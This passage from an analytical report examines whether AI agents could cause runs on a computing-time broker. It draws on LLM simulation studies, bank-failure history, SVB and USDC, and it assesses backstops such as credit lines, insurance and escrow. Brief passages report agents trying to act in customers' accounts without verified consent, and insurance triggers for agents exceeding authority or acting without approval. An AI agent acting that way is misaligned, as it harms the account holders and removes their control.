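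The prompt also told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if the risk of default was high or rising, if their neighbours were worried or if many people had withdrawn in the last round. The simulation therefore partly tested whether the model followed instructions. Replacing the model with a simple formula gave the same order of failures and a similar tipping point for contagion, which suggests that the simulation's structure mattered more than the model's reasoning.

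### Why the studies seem to disagree

Anand and colleagues conclude that language models are less prone to runs than Q-learning, but in FRAIL language models caused failures most of the time. The results differ partly because they cover different conditions. In the fund, every language-model investor stayed when θ was above 0.76, where staying is better whatever the others do. FRAIL's bank has no such safe range, because a depositor that stays while nine others leave gets back at most 84 cents. The comparable range in the fund lies between the bounds, and the language models split there too.

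The same level of caution also produces very different results depending on whether agents decide once or repeatedly. In the fund, investors decide once. If each of the 30 who can redeem has a 10% chance of doing so, about three leave and the other 27 are barely affected. In FRAIL, depositors with a 10% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds nearly always cause the bank to fail. The fund is also less prone to collapse by design, since 20 of its 50 investors never redeem and it can always pay those who do.

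The results also depend on the choice of model. Anand and colleagues tested only DeepSeek R1, and a later DeepSeek model was the only one whose bank survived all five of FRAIL's baseline bank runs. If they had chosen a GPT model, language models might have looked much less stable. But with the same later DeepSeek model, the borrower survived none of the five rollovers, so the model does not have a general tendency to stay. The borrower's thin cushion does not fully explain the difference. If agents had a steady 20% chance of leaving at every decision, the bank would almost always fail, while the borrower would fail before round 4 in only about 43% of episodes. DeepSeek's creditors must have been far more likely to leave than its depositors.

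Nobody has yet separated these explanations. A direct test would be to give the same model FRAIL's bank for a single round and the fund for twelve rounds, and ask for a plain choice in both.

### A test for the broker

Suppose an operator wants to know whether the ten clients could cause a run on the broker with $300 in cash and $700 in computing capacity. The operator could use the following procedure, which is meant to address the weaknesses of the earlier studies.

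1. Check that the broker could pay everyone if all ten clients stayed, as this one could. Then let one client choose while the other nine are locked in. It should prefer $114 at the end of the month to $100 now. Anand and colleagues ran a similar check with a single investor, and both kinds of AI switched close to the correct point. A client that leaves when it has nobody else to worry about has misread the terms.
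2. Test on both sides of the tipping point. If the broker can resell capacity for 98% of its cost, a client should stay whatever the others do, so a mass exit points to a fault in the agents. At 90%, the averaging favours staying, but a run is still possible if the clients share a feed. At 70% it favours leaving, and a collapse there reveals more about the broker's terms than about the clients. These figures assume a single decision, so the operator should run a one-round version first.
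3. Replace the agents with dice. Running the same simulation with clients that leave at a fixed rate shows how often the broker fails through chance alone. FRAIL's software already accepts rule-based agents through the same interface as language models. If agents state probabilities, the operator should also run a version in which they choose outright.
4. Mix the models in roughly the proportions expected in the market. Neither FRAIL nor the fund experiment did this, and Anand and colleagues name it as a next step.
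5. Run the test with communication on and off, and with some of the messages false.
6. Vary the number of clients, the number of rounds and what the clients remember.

The fourth and fifth steps belong together because communication can matter most when the models differ. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a stag hunt, a game in which players earn most by cooperating but can settle for a smaller, safe payoff alone. Four different models cooperated 0% of the time without messages and 96.7% of the time when each could first send a single word. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%. The main experiment used older models, but the effect is so large that testing only identical, silent clients could mislead us about a mixed market in which agents talk.

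Agents can cooperate more and still end up worse off. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, where players contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. In the broker's case, a client that announces it will stay could lose its money to clients that say the same and then leave. The test should therefore measure how much money each client ends up with, as well as whether the broker survives.

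Memory can also make agents more cautious. Madmoun and Lahlou gave some agents written lessons from earlier games in which cooperating had not been worthwhile. In a later game where cooperation could work, those agents earned 27% less than agents with no lessons. Agents that had played the same earlier games but received neutral advice did not have this problem. Similarly, a client whose notes describe a previous broker's collapse may leave a sound broker, so the test should give clients the kind of memory they will have in actual use.

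The number of agents and whether the game has a fixed end can also change the result. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses whether to attack, and any attack ends the game. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in conflict. Adding players raised this to 81.3%, and giving the game a fixed end raised it to 100%. Attacking a rival differs from leaving a broker, but in both cases fear of being second is a reason to act first. Results for ten clients may not hold for a hundred, and clients that know the broker's contract ends on Friday may behave differently from clients that don't.

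Throughout the test, the operator should log separately what each client decided, what the others were told and what the software carried out. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the stag hunt in which groups of five copies of a model succeeded if at least three cooperated. The software secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the messages that others saw and in the result. With four of the five players reversed, at least three chose to cooperate in 78% of rounds, but the group succeeded in only 12%. The reversal itself caused most of the collapse, though the players also became somewhat less willing to cooperate. Without separate logs, the operator could blame nervous clients for a run on the broker when a faulty payment system had turned refund enquiries into withdrawals.

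### How many runs are enough

Five episodes are enough to reveal a dramatic difference, but too few to establish that an arrangement is safe. With a 45% chance of failure in each episode, a model would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. So although DeepSeek had a perfect record with the bank, its true failure rate could be as high as about 45%, by the usual 95% standard. The four models that lost all five episodes might not always lose, either. Fu and colleagues give a range of 0% to 43% for their true survival rate and treat rankings of individual models as descriptive.

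To rule out a failure rate of p, testers need n runs without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 45% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the total needed rises to 473. With ten clients deciding in each of 12 rounds, 300 runs would take up to 36,000 model calls for every combination of settings. An operator could first use rule-based agents to find the settings where the outcome is most uncertain, then run the model-based agents on those settings.

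Comparing two designs can also take many runs. If a new refund policy cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the operator needs about 200 runs of each policy for a good chance of detecting the improvement. With five runs of each, even a change from zero surviving runs to three could easily be luck.

These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. The ten clients in one run influence one another, so they count as one observation. The results also depend on the model. FRAIL's 77% averages seven models whose banks failed in anywhere from none to all of their five episodes, so it does not predict the failure rate of a market that uses one of them. The operator has to repeat the runs for the mix of models that the clients use, and again when a supplier replaces one of those models with a new version.

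## Comparing the models with real runs

In Fu and colleagues' simulations, a bank that could have paid everyone failed 77% of the time. Real banks fail far less often, and economists disagree about how often runs have caused sound banks to fail. If runs almost never do, a market of agents needs good auditors more than protection from panic.

### What the failure records show

The longest-running evidence comes from the United States, where depositors had no federal insurance until 1934 and so had good reason to worry about being last in the queue to withdraw. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses balance sheets from about 37,000 US banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed.

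Most of the failing banks had been in visible trouble for years, with rising bad loans, shrinking capital and a growing reliance on expensive borrowing. A bank in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on such borrowing had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years, at least ten times the average. Even before deposit insurance, when a simple statistical model using published accounts compared a bank that failed within a year with one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the failing bank 86% of the time. Failures that involved runs were about as predictable as other failures. They would probably have been harder to predict if panics struck sound banks at random.

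Runs were common. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) report in *Bank Failures*, a later review of the evidence, that before deposit insurance the average failing bank lost 14% of its deposits just before it closed. The money eventually recovered from failed banks' assets covered only 75% of their debts on average, and 72% for banks that had suffered a run. This suggests that most of those banks were already insolvent when the run began.

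Closing a bank can itself destroy value, so a low recovery doesn't prove that the bank was insolvent beforehand. Correia and colleagues therefore estimate that 8% of the failures before deposit insurance were runs on solvent banks if closing a bank destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth of the bank's value. They consider both assumptions extreme. Government examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures.

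### Runs that banks survived

Lists of bank failures leave out runs that banks survived. To find those runs, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to help search 372 million newspaper articles for *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*. They identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. About 0.39% of national banks suffered a run in an average year, and 1.4% in a crisis year. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, but more of the banks that suffered runs survived than failed.

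Whether a bank survived a run depended mainly on its health. The weakest tenth had a 59% chance of failing after a run, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. The runs closest to Diamond and Dybvig's panic are those that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, with no connection to the bank's condition or the economy. Correia and colleagues found 53 such runs among national banks. Only about six of the banks (11%) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%.

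This is a problem for the standard models, in which a run normally destroys the bank. Real banks had options that the models omit. Owners put in more money, and other banks made loans. Clearinghouses, which were associations of local banks, lent money or inspected the books in 11% of runs. In 28% of the runs that banks survived, the bank closed temporarily. The broker has no such help, and its code pays refunds until the money is gone. Sound banks survived partly because they could get help, so their survival is only partly reassuring.

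The newspaper data also support the distinction between the spread of losses and the spread of doubt. Banks were more likely to fail when a run followed a rise in local business failures, since they had lent to those businesses. They were less likely to fail when the run followed runs on other banks in the same city, probably because nervous depositors were fleeing healthy banks.

Among banks that survived a run, deposits and loans fell by about 7% of the banks' previous assets and stayed lower for more than four years. The effect was concentrated in weak banks and was too small to detect reliably in strong ones. The network models with hysteresis would predict lasting damage, but they don't explain why strong banks mostly escaped it.

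### How much room this leaves for panic

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz made the best-known case that panic caused bank failures, arguing in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that runs destroyed many solvent banks during the Great Depression. Friedman later called the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank". Other historians have since pointed to its large property loans in a falling market, its lending to insiders and its fraudulent accounts.

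The Depression is still the strongest evidence for their view. At its height, more banks failed than the banks' earlier financial statements would have predicted, and failing banks lost more of their deposits than in other periods. A study of Federal Reserve records by the economist Gary Richardson also suggests that lack of cash played a larger part then than at most other times. Correia and colleagues accept that contagion and falling asset prices may have added to the failures, although examiners found very poor assets at the banks that closed.

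A global game also predicts weak accounts before a failure. In the 50-investor fund, the active investors leave whenever θ is below 0.572, but leaving is justified only below 0.50. So about 13% of the runs (0.072 ÷ 0.572) hit a fund that would have paid everyone. That share is between the historical estimates of 8% and 22%. The match is partly luck, because the fund's designers assumed that every value of θ was equally likely. But it means that the historical record is evidence mainly against panics that occur at random, and much weaker evidence against panics that bring down institutions already close to failure.

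The recovery test could also give the wrong answer for a market of agents. Suppose all ten clients run on the broker that has $300 in cash and $700 of computing capacity. The broker pays three clients and closes, owing the other seven $700. Selling the capacity at 70% of cost raises $490, or 70 cents for each dollar owed, slightly less than the average for failed banks that had suffered a run. An examiner who assumed that closure had destroyed a fifth of the capacity's value would estimate that it had been worth $612, less than the $700 owed, and would conclude that the broker had been insolvent, even though the capacity would have been worth $840 at the end of the month.

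The test is more reliable for old banks than for brokers of computing time, because receivers could collect on a failed bank's loans over several years and tried to avoid forced sales. Computing time is worthless once its hour has passed, so anyone investigating a failed broker would need to estimate what its capacity would have earned if the clients had stayed.

### Three modern cases

The three cases below involve lenders or depositors who could leave much faster than those in the historical data.

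| | Lending between banks, 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | USDC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy on 15 September | The bank's announcement on 8 March of a $1.8 billion loss on bonds | Circle's disclosure on 10 March that $3.3 billion of its reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank |
| Worst point | 10 October | 9 and 10 March | 11 March |
| Scale | The extra interest on three-month loans reached about 3.6 percentage points, up from 0.1 before the crisis | Depositors withdrew $42 billion and asked for about $100 billion more | The price of a one-dollar token fell to about 87 cents |
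| Soundness | Varied from bank to bank, and lenders could not easily tell | Close to insolvent at market prices | Up to 8% short, depending on what Circle got back |
| What ended it | Central bank loans, state guarantees and new capital | Closure, then a government guarantee of all deposits | The same guarantee |

*Stressed, Not Frozen* (Afonso, Kovner and Schoar, 2011) found that overnight lending between US banks did not stop altogether in 2008. After Lehman failed, lenders looked more closely at who was borrowing, and large banks that were performing poorly had to pay more to borrow. This fits how lenders behave in Anand, Gai and Marsili's model, where they review each borrower's position, better than it fits the model's sudden collapse of the whole network.

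The extra interest first jumped in August 2007 and did not fall back near its old level until well into 2009. This slow recovery looks like hysteresis, but lenders may have been responding to continuing bad news, since banks were still uncovering mortgage losses during those two years.

Silicon Valley Bank is a better test of speed. It had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, some 94% of them above the insurance limit. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, a figure also given in Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure*. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, whereas the average failing bank before deposit insurance lost 14% between its last accounts and its closure. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank the next morning, before it could process another $100 billion of withdrawal requests.

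Simulations can miss this speed. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* based its depositors' social network on Twitter activity during that month, but capped withdrawals at 10% of initial deposits per round. If a round stands for a day, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew money more than twice as fast as the simulation allowed.

It is harder to say whether the bank was solvent. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity by about $15 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of capital. Correia and colleagues cite such losses as evidence that the failures of March 2023 fit the historical pattern. But the bonds were mostly government-backed and would have paid in full at maturity. If depositors had stayed and accepted low interest until then, the bank might have recovered, so its solvency depended partly on what they did.

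Other banks had similar problems but did not suffer a run. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a tenth of US banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank, relative to their size, and only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. The losses made a bank vulnerable, but whether depositors could lose money by staying seems to have determined where a run began. According to American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank were three of the four largest bank failures in US history, and each lost a huge amount of deposits before it failed.

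Circle was itself one of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. It had ordered transfers out of the bank on 9 March, but they had not gone through when the bank closed, so $3.3 billion of roughly $40 billion in USDC reserves was stuck. The banks that Circle used to pay out dollars were shut for the weekend, so holders who did not want to wait had to sell their tokens on crypto exchanges, which stay open on weekends.

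If Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, the remaining reserves would have been worth about 92 cents per token, but the market price fell below that. One possible reason is the advantage of redeeming first. If holders had redeemed a third of the tokens for a full dollar on Monday, and Circle had recovered nothing from the bank, the reserves would have come to just under 88 cents for each remaining token. Selling in a thin weekend market could also have pushed the price down.

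Much of that weekend's trading went through automated market makers, programs that hold a pool of tokens and set prices by formula. As people sold USDC into these pools, the programs lowered its price. Another program, run by the crypto lender MakerDAO, kept exchanging USDC one for one for MakerDAO's own stablecoin, DAI. USDC made up much of DAI's backing, and DAI also fell to around 90 cents. Both kinds of program followed fixed rules and did not predict what other traders would do. Traders also used bots, but it is unclear how much of the selling the bots did.

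Circle promised on Saturday to cover any shortfall from its own resources, and the price partly recovered. It returned to nearly a dollar on Monday, after the US authorities announced on Sunday evening that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would get all their money. A similar fall in price today would hit nearly every agent that pays through x402.

All three runs began with real losses, so none is a clear case of panic destroying a sound institution. In each, the people leaving had trouble telling how large the losses were or who would bear them.

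### The dispute over AI agents and bank deposits

Officials worried about automated withdrawals before agents were handling much money. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that could instantly move a customer's deposits between banks based on criteria such as interest rates or perceived safety, and says runs might become much more frequent.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr (2026) warned that agents might speed up withdrawals when banks were under stress. He said agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of instability and move money on their own, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes", which would leave banks and regulators too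 little time to react (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*).

Barr also said that major banks, which he did not name, had already found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched the customers' instructions. This is a security problem, but Barr did not say that any of these agents had joined a mass withdrawal, and he discussed runs only as a possibility.

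News coverage can make the evidence for agent-driven runs look stronger than it is. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest stability report named AI as a risk, but the survey concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

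Six weeks earlier, on 1 October, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that an agent would sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. Barr was describing what agents might do in a crisis, while the experts were judging how likely that was in the near future, so the two views do not directly contradict each other.

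The sceptics' argument is persuasive for household bank accounts. Most people have little to gain by running because their deposits are insured, and an agent can't move money until its owner gives it access. An agent might still move insured deposits to earn more interest, which would use up the bank's cash as a run would.

Neither obstacle protects the broker much. Its clients are agents that hold the keys to their wallets and can demand refunds at any hour. Inertia disappears once a principal tells an agent to watch the broker and leave at the first sign of trouble. The clients also have no deposit insurance.

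As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a run among AI agents. The closest real events are the fall in USDC and the flash crash of 2010. People drove much of the selling in USDC, and the programs involved followed fixed formulas. In the flash crash, automated traders rushed to sell shares but were not withdrawing money from a common fund.

The absence of a documented run is weak evidence that agents are safe. Agents have paid one another little money so far, and most of their payments leave no balance to withdraw. A small run might also go unnoticed, because blockchain records would show the withdrawals but not the reasons for them.

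### How agents differ from bank depositors

Failure rates from old banks cannot simply be applied to brokers, partly because bank depositors were slow to react. Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors were slow because failures were so predictable, and attentive depositors would have read the same accounts and left sooner. Slow depositors protect a sound bank, because a depositor deciding whether to leave knows that many others will stay.

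Inattentive clients can protect the broker from a run. Suppose five of the ten clients never check on it and always stay until the end of the month. Each of the other five then faces at most four other departures. Even if all four leave, staying pays $111 and leaving pays $100, so the attentive clients have no reason to run. With only four inattentive clients, each attentive client could face five other departures, which would cut the payoff from staying to $99 and make a run possible. The broker loses this protection when all ten clients are agents that check a price feed every minute.

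Attention also has benefits. Many historical depositors kept their money in banks whose published accounts already showed serious trouble, and creditors lost money in 81% of failures. Agents that read a broker's accounts every day could leave a bad broker before it lost more of its clients' money. Faster exits could also close sound brokers, so whether they would do more good than harm depends on how well agents can tell sound brokers from bad ones, and the historical data cannot settle that.

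The ways that real runs ended are also hard to apply to the broker. Old banks could turn to their owners and to one another for help, and governments or central banks ended all three modern runs. The broker's clients have no reason to expect a rescue unless someone has arranged one in advance.

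## Setting up a backstop

The broker's operator could arrange a rescue in advance by getting a third party to promise a backstop. If the clients believe the promise, it may never cost the third party anything.

### Why a promise can be enough

Diamond and Dybvig made this argument for government deposit insurance. The government guarantees the promised amount to everyone who withdraws. Depositors who can wait then have no reason to care what the others do, so they wait, and the government doesn't have to pay out on the guarantee.

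The guarantee has to be affordable even if nearly everyone withdraws, or nobody would believe it. In Diamond's example, the bank owes its hundred depositors $128 on demand and can raise only $100. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the government fills the gap with a tax that it sets after seeing how many people have withdrawn. The tax can recover money from depositors who have already left, which the bank can't do. In a mass withdrawal, the government would take 28 cents of each $1.28 and put it back into the bank. Depositors who withdrew would then keep $1 each, while those who waited would get $2. Patient depositors can work this out beforehand, so they wait, and the government never has to levy the tax as long as ordinary withdrawals are predictable.

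A private insurer has no power to tax, so Diamond and Dybvig say it must hold reserves to be believed. That limits how much it can guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to a loan. Suppose the broker with $300 in cash and $700 of computing capacity has a free credit line of $700 from a lender, repayable at the end of the month. The broker never has to sell capacity early, so if k clients leave, each one that stays gets:

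$100 + $140 / (10 − k)

That comes to $114 if nobody leaves, and it rises with each departure because fewer clients share the $140 profit on the capacity. No client gains by joining a rush, so the broker never has to draw on the credit line because of a panic. It would borrow only if more than three clients needed their money for reasons of their own.

| Other clients that leave | A client that stays gets, with no line | With a $200 line | With a $700 line |
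|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $114 | $114 | $114 |
| 3 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 5 | $99 | $128 | $128 |
| 6 | $81 | $117 | $135 |
| 7 | $51 | $99 | $147 |
| 8 | $0 | $63 | $170 |
| 9 | $0 | $0 | $240 |

### When the line is too small or in doubt

With a $200 line, the broker can pay five clients without selling anything. A run is still possible, because a client that expects seven or more others to leave is better off leaving too. If all ten ask for their money, the broker draws the $200, sells all its capacity and pays out $990. The clients lose almost nothing, but the lender loses its entire $200, so a small line can cost its provider more than a large one.

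A $200 backstop is almost exactly the break-even size under the averaging used to find the tipping point, because staying pays $99.70 on average and leaving pays $99.90. At about $404, staying is at least as good as leaving even for a client that expects the other nine to leave. An operator who can't get $700 should aim for at least $404. These figures assume the lender lets the broker sell capacity while the broker still owes money.

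Now suppose the line is $700 but the clients think the lender might refuse to pay. A client that cares only about its average payoff should stay if it puts the chance of payment at 56% or more, whatever it expects the others to do. If it treats every number of leavers as equally likely, 27% is enough. The 27% figure is probably too low, since the agents in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank left sooner than that assumption justified. A client instructed never to risk its deposit might leave if it has any doubt that the lender will pay.

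A client that is certain of the credit line can ignore other clients' doubts, because it gets at least $114 even if they all leave. The lender can make clients nearly certain by locking the $700 in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met. Every client's software could check that the money is there. At an interest rate of 5% a year, keeping $700 idle for a month costs about $3.

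### Who could provide the money

The main kinds of backstop differ in who bears the cost and in how much money has to be ready.

| Backstop | Who pays | When the money must be ready | Size for the broker | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance of claims | An insurer, from premiums or taxes | As soon as an unpaid client needs it | $100 of cover per client, costing $210 in total after a full run | Losses beyond the insurer's reserves |
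| Lender of last resort | A lender, which gets its money back if the broker is sound | Before the fourth refund | $404 to $700 | An insolvent broker |
| Collateral | The broker's operator | In advance | $210 in cash | Losses larger than the collateral |
| Escrow | The clients, whose money stays with a neutral holder | In advance | All $1,000 | Money the broker must spend before it can deliver |
| Default fund | Every broker that belongs to the fund | Before the fourth refund | $404 to $700 for each broker facing a run | Runs on many members at once |
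| Guarantee | A platform or the broker's principal | Before the fourth refund | $404 to $700 | Trouble at the guarantor |

### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance has to cover the whole claim to stop a run. Suppose an insurer guarantees each client $80. A client that expects the other nine to leave gets $80 by staying. If it leaves too, it gets $95 on average, because only the last two in the queue need the insurance. So it leaves, and it would do the same at any level of cover below $100. Dybvig similarly told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance is better for banks.

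But full cover creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the broker could swap its capacity for a speculative contract that is equally likely to be worth $1,400 or nothing. Without insurance, the clients would average $100 each instead of $114, so they would object. With full insurance, they would get $170 each if the contract paid and $100 if it didn't, an average of $135, and the insurer would lose $350 on average.

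There are three standard replies, and each has limits:

- **Premiums.** If the insurer charged $350 for covering the speculative contract, the clients would prefer the safe one. This works only if the insurer can see what the broker buys and adjust the price before it buys it.
- **Capital.** The people who gain from the risk can put up money that is lost before the insurer pays. Here the clients share the profits, and a locked contribution of $42 from each would remove the gain from gambling. But that ties up $420 to protect $1,000 of deposits.
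- **Limits on cover.** Guaranteeing only $58 per client would also remove the gain from gambling, but any cover below $100 leaves a run possible. Locked capital avoids this problem because nobody can withdraw it in a panic.

Diamond and Dybvig's model has no moral hazard, because its bank can invest only in a single riskless project. They expected real insurance to need regulation too, which they compared to the conditions that bondholders impose on a borrower. Brokers may be easier to restrict than banks were, since an insurer could require them to run code that buys only from approved suppliers. Insured clients would still have less reason to watch the broker themselves.

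### Lending to a broker within minutes

The classic rules for a lender of last resort come from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). In the usual summary, the lender should lend freely to solvent borrowers against good collateral, charge a high rate, and announce this policy before a crisis.

Even if nine clients left and the broker had to borrow $600, it could pay 23% interest for the month and still have $100 for the client that stayed. Selling capacity is far more expensive, because the broker gives up $171 of month-end value for each $100 it raises.

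Collateral is harder, because its value depends on when the lender expects to sell it. The capacity would support a loan of $490 at today's sale price, or the full $700 at its month-end value of $840. The smaller loan plus the broker's cash would be too little to pay all ten clients. Diamond and Dybvig describe a central bank doing the equivalent of lending against the higher value, by buying a bank's assets for more than they would fetch in a forced sale. A lender that accepts only today's price gives the broker little more than the broker could raise by selling the capacity.

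But the month-end value is a forecast, and the broker is solvent only if the capacity turns out to be worth at least $700. Suppose the lender estimates $840, with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $100. The broker then has an 8% chance of being insolvent, and a lender that advanced the full $700 would lose about $4 on average. If computing prices had fallen and the estimate were $740, the chance would be 34% and the average loss $23. Interest could cover either loss, so the lender could charge for its uncertainty instead of deciding whether the broker is solvent. Charging interest doesn't help much against fraud, where the contract might not exist.

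The economist Charles Goodhart has called it a myth that a central bank can determine solvency in the time available during a crisis. Agents would leave far less time. A lender can do the slow checks before a crisis, by confirming with the supplier that the contract exists and reviewing the broker's debts each evening. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let an agent certify that it has enough funds without revealing its balance. Such a certificate could confirm the broker's cash in seconds, but it wouldn't show debts recorded elsewhere or what computing time will be worth in three weeks.

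Preparation by borrowers matters too. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that in 2022 the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed, and that it lacked the arrangements to pledge collateral when it needed cash.

Lending to an insolvent broker can leave the clients that stay worse off. Suppose the capacity will be worth only $500, so the broker has $800 to cover $1,000 of claims. If it closed at once and held the capacity to the end of the month, each client would get $80. If a lender advances $400 and seven clients leave with $100 each, the other three get only $33 each after the broker repays the loan.

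A lender that reserves the right to refuse can avoid such loans, but then the clients have to guess what it will do. Diamond and Dybvig point out that these expectations can themselves set off a run, citing the Fed's reluctance to lend in the 1930s. If the lender must always pay, borrowers have reason to take the same risks as one another, because the lender will rescue them all together. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that once a bank's assets are risky, a lender of last resort can't be as credible as deposit insurance, which binds the insurer and can still include penalties for the bank's owners and managers.

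A reasonable compromise for the broker is a credit line that the lender reviews each evening and cannot cancel until the next review. The lender accepts the risk of a day's losses to make its commitment credible. A line that shrank automatically whenever computing prices fell would protect the lender better, but each cut would be a public signal to leave.

### Collateral, shared funds and guarantees

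Collateral avoids any argument about whether someone will pay, because the money is already set aside. For the broker, $210 in cash is enough, as long as only the clients can claim it. If the operator instead used a crypto token whose price fell along with computing prices, the collateral would lose value just when the clients needed it.

Escrow protects buyers that can keep their payment locked until delivery, but *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that some jobs can't be done this way. An agent writing a report needs only its fee, which can stay in escrow until the buyer has checked the work, while an agent that trades currency needs the customer's money before there is any result to check. For jobs of the second kind, the paper proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that adds an underwriter, who takes on the risk for a fee and may require collateral from the agent.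 The broker also needs the money up front, since it can't buy capacity with funds that stay in escrow.

A default fund spreads the cost over many members. Financial clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers, use such funds together with collateral from each trader. Suppose ten brokers like this one each pay $50 into a fund. If one broker faced a run, it could borrow $500, enough to make staying the better choice for each client whatever the others did. If two faced runs at once, each could borrow $250, and the averaging would still favour staying, although a run would be possible. If three did, each could borrow only $167, and the averaging would no longer favour staying. Three runs in one morning are quite likely if the brokers' clients all read the same price feed. The fund must also prevent members from withdrawing their contributions at short notice, or it could suffer a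 run itself.

A platform or principal can give a guarantee without setting money aside. This is cheap, but payment is less certain. Diamond and Dybvig note that companies with short-term debts often arrange a bank credit line in case their lenders refuse to renew, and that a bank with insured deposits can provide such a line. An $80 line would protect the research agent that had $20 in cash and owed its five data suppliers $100 that night. But a wallet platform that funded the line from its customers' balances might face withdrawals on the same day the agent needed the money.

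The developers of the underlying models are unlikely to act as guarantors. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

### What protects AI agents in 2026

Insurance for AI agents already exists, but it covers mistakes and misuse. The triggers for one policy launched in November include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without approval, leaking data, giving inaccurate output or being manipulated (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). One of the insurer's examples is an agent that pays cancelled orders and can't recover all the money because the supplier goes into liquidation. In a run on the broker, every agent may have worked as intended, in which case none of these triggers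 would apply.

The limits can also be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Insurers already use some of the standard responses to moral hazard. AIUC, a start-up that combines audits of agents with insurance, bases its prices on how safe the system is, according to Fortune (2025). Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor a company's agents and block bad actions before insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). To insure against runs, insurers would need different information, such as how much cash a broker holds, what its assets would fetch today and how many of its clients use the same feed.

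Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a faster alternative, in which an agent's provider locks up a reserve and registers rules that the agent must follow. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim, and the provider has three days to supply its records to an independent verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, or the provider fails to produce matching records, the contract pays the customer. In tests, the system detected violations in 64% of the agent sessions with violations, or 80% when the agents kept better records. But a client that withdraws money it is entitled to breaks no rule, so the contract would not cover losses from such withdrawals. The contract also pays claims in the order customers file them, so if a fault affected many customers at once, those who filed later might have to wait for the provider to add money to the reserve.

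*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that agents post a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. An agent would forfeit its bond to an insurance pool or the injured party if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A client that leaves a sound broker because it expects others to leave is neither malicious nor clearly negligent, so it would keep its bond.

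Buyer protection on cards has the same gap. American Express announced cover for mistakes by registered agents in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cover applies when a purchase differs from what the cardholder approved. The customer must first try to return the item, and a claim may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as to buy the "best" one. For ordinary billing disputes, LA County DCBA, a consumer protection office, says the card company has 30 days to acknowledge a complaint and 90 days or two billing cycles to investigate. Those time limits are acceptable for a mistaken purchase, but the broker could run out of cash in seconds.

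Agent marketplaces offer escrow to protect buyers against non-delivery. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract that releases the hiring agent's payment once the other agent submits cryptographic proof that it has finished. The payment is safe from a run, but the escrow has no money to lend a seller that loses its other customers or whose creditors demand repayment.

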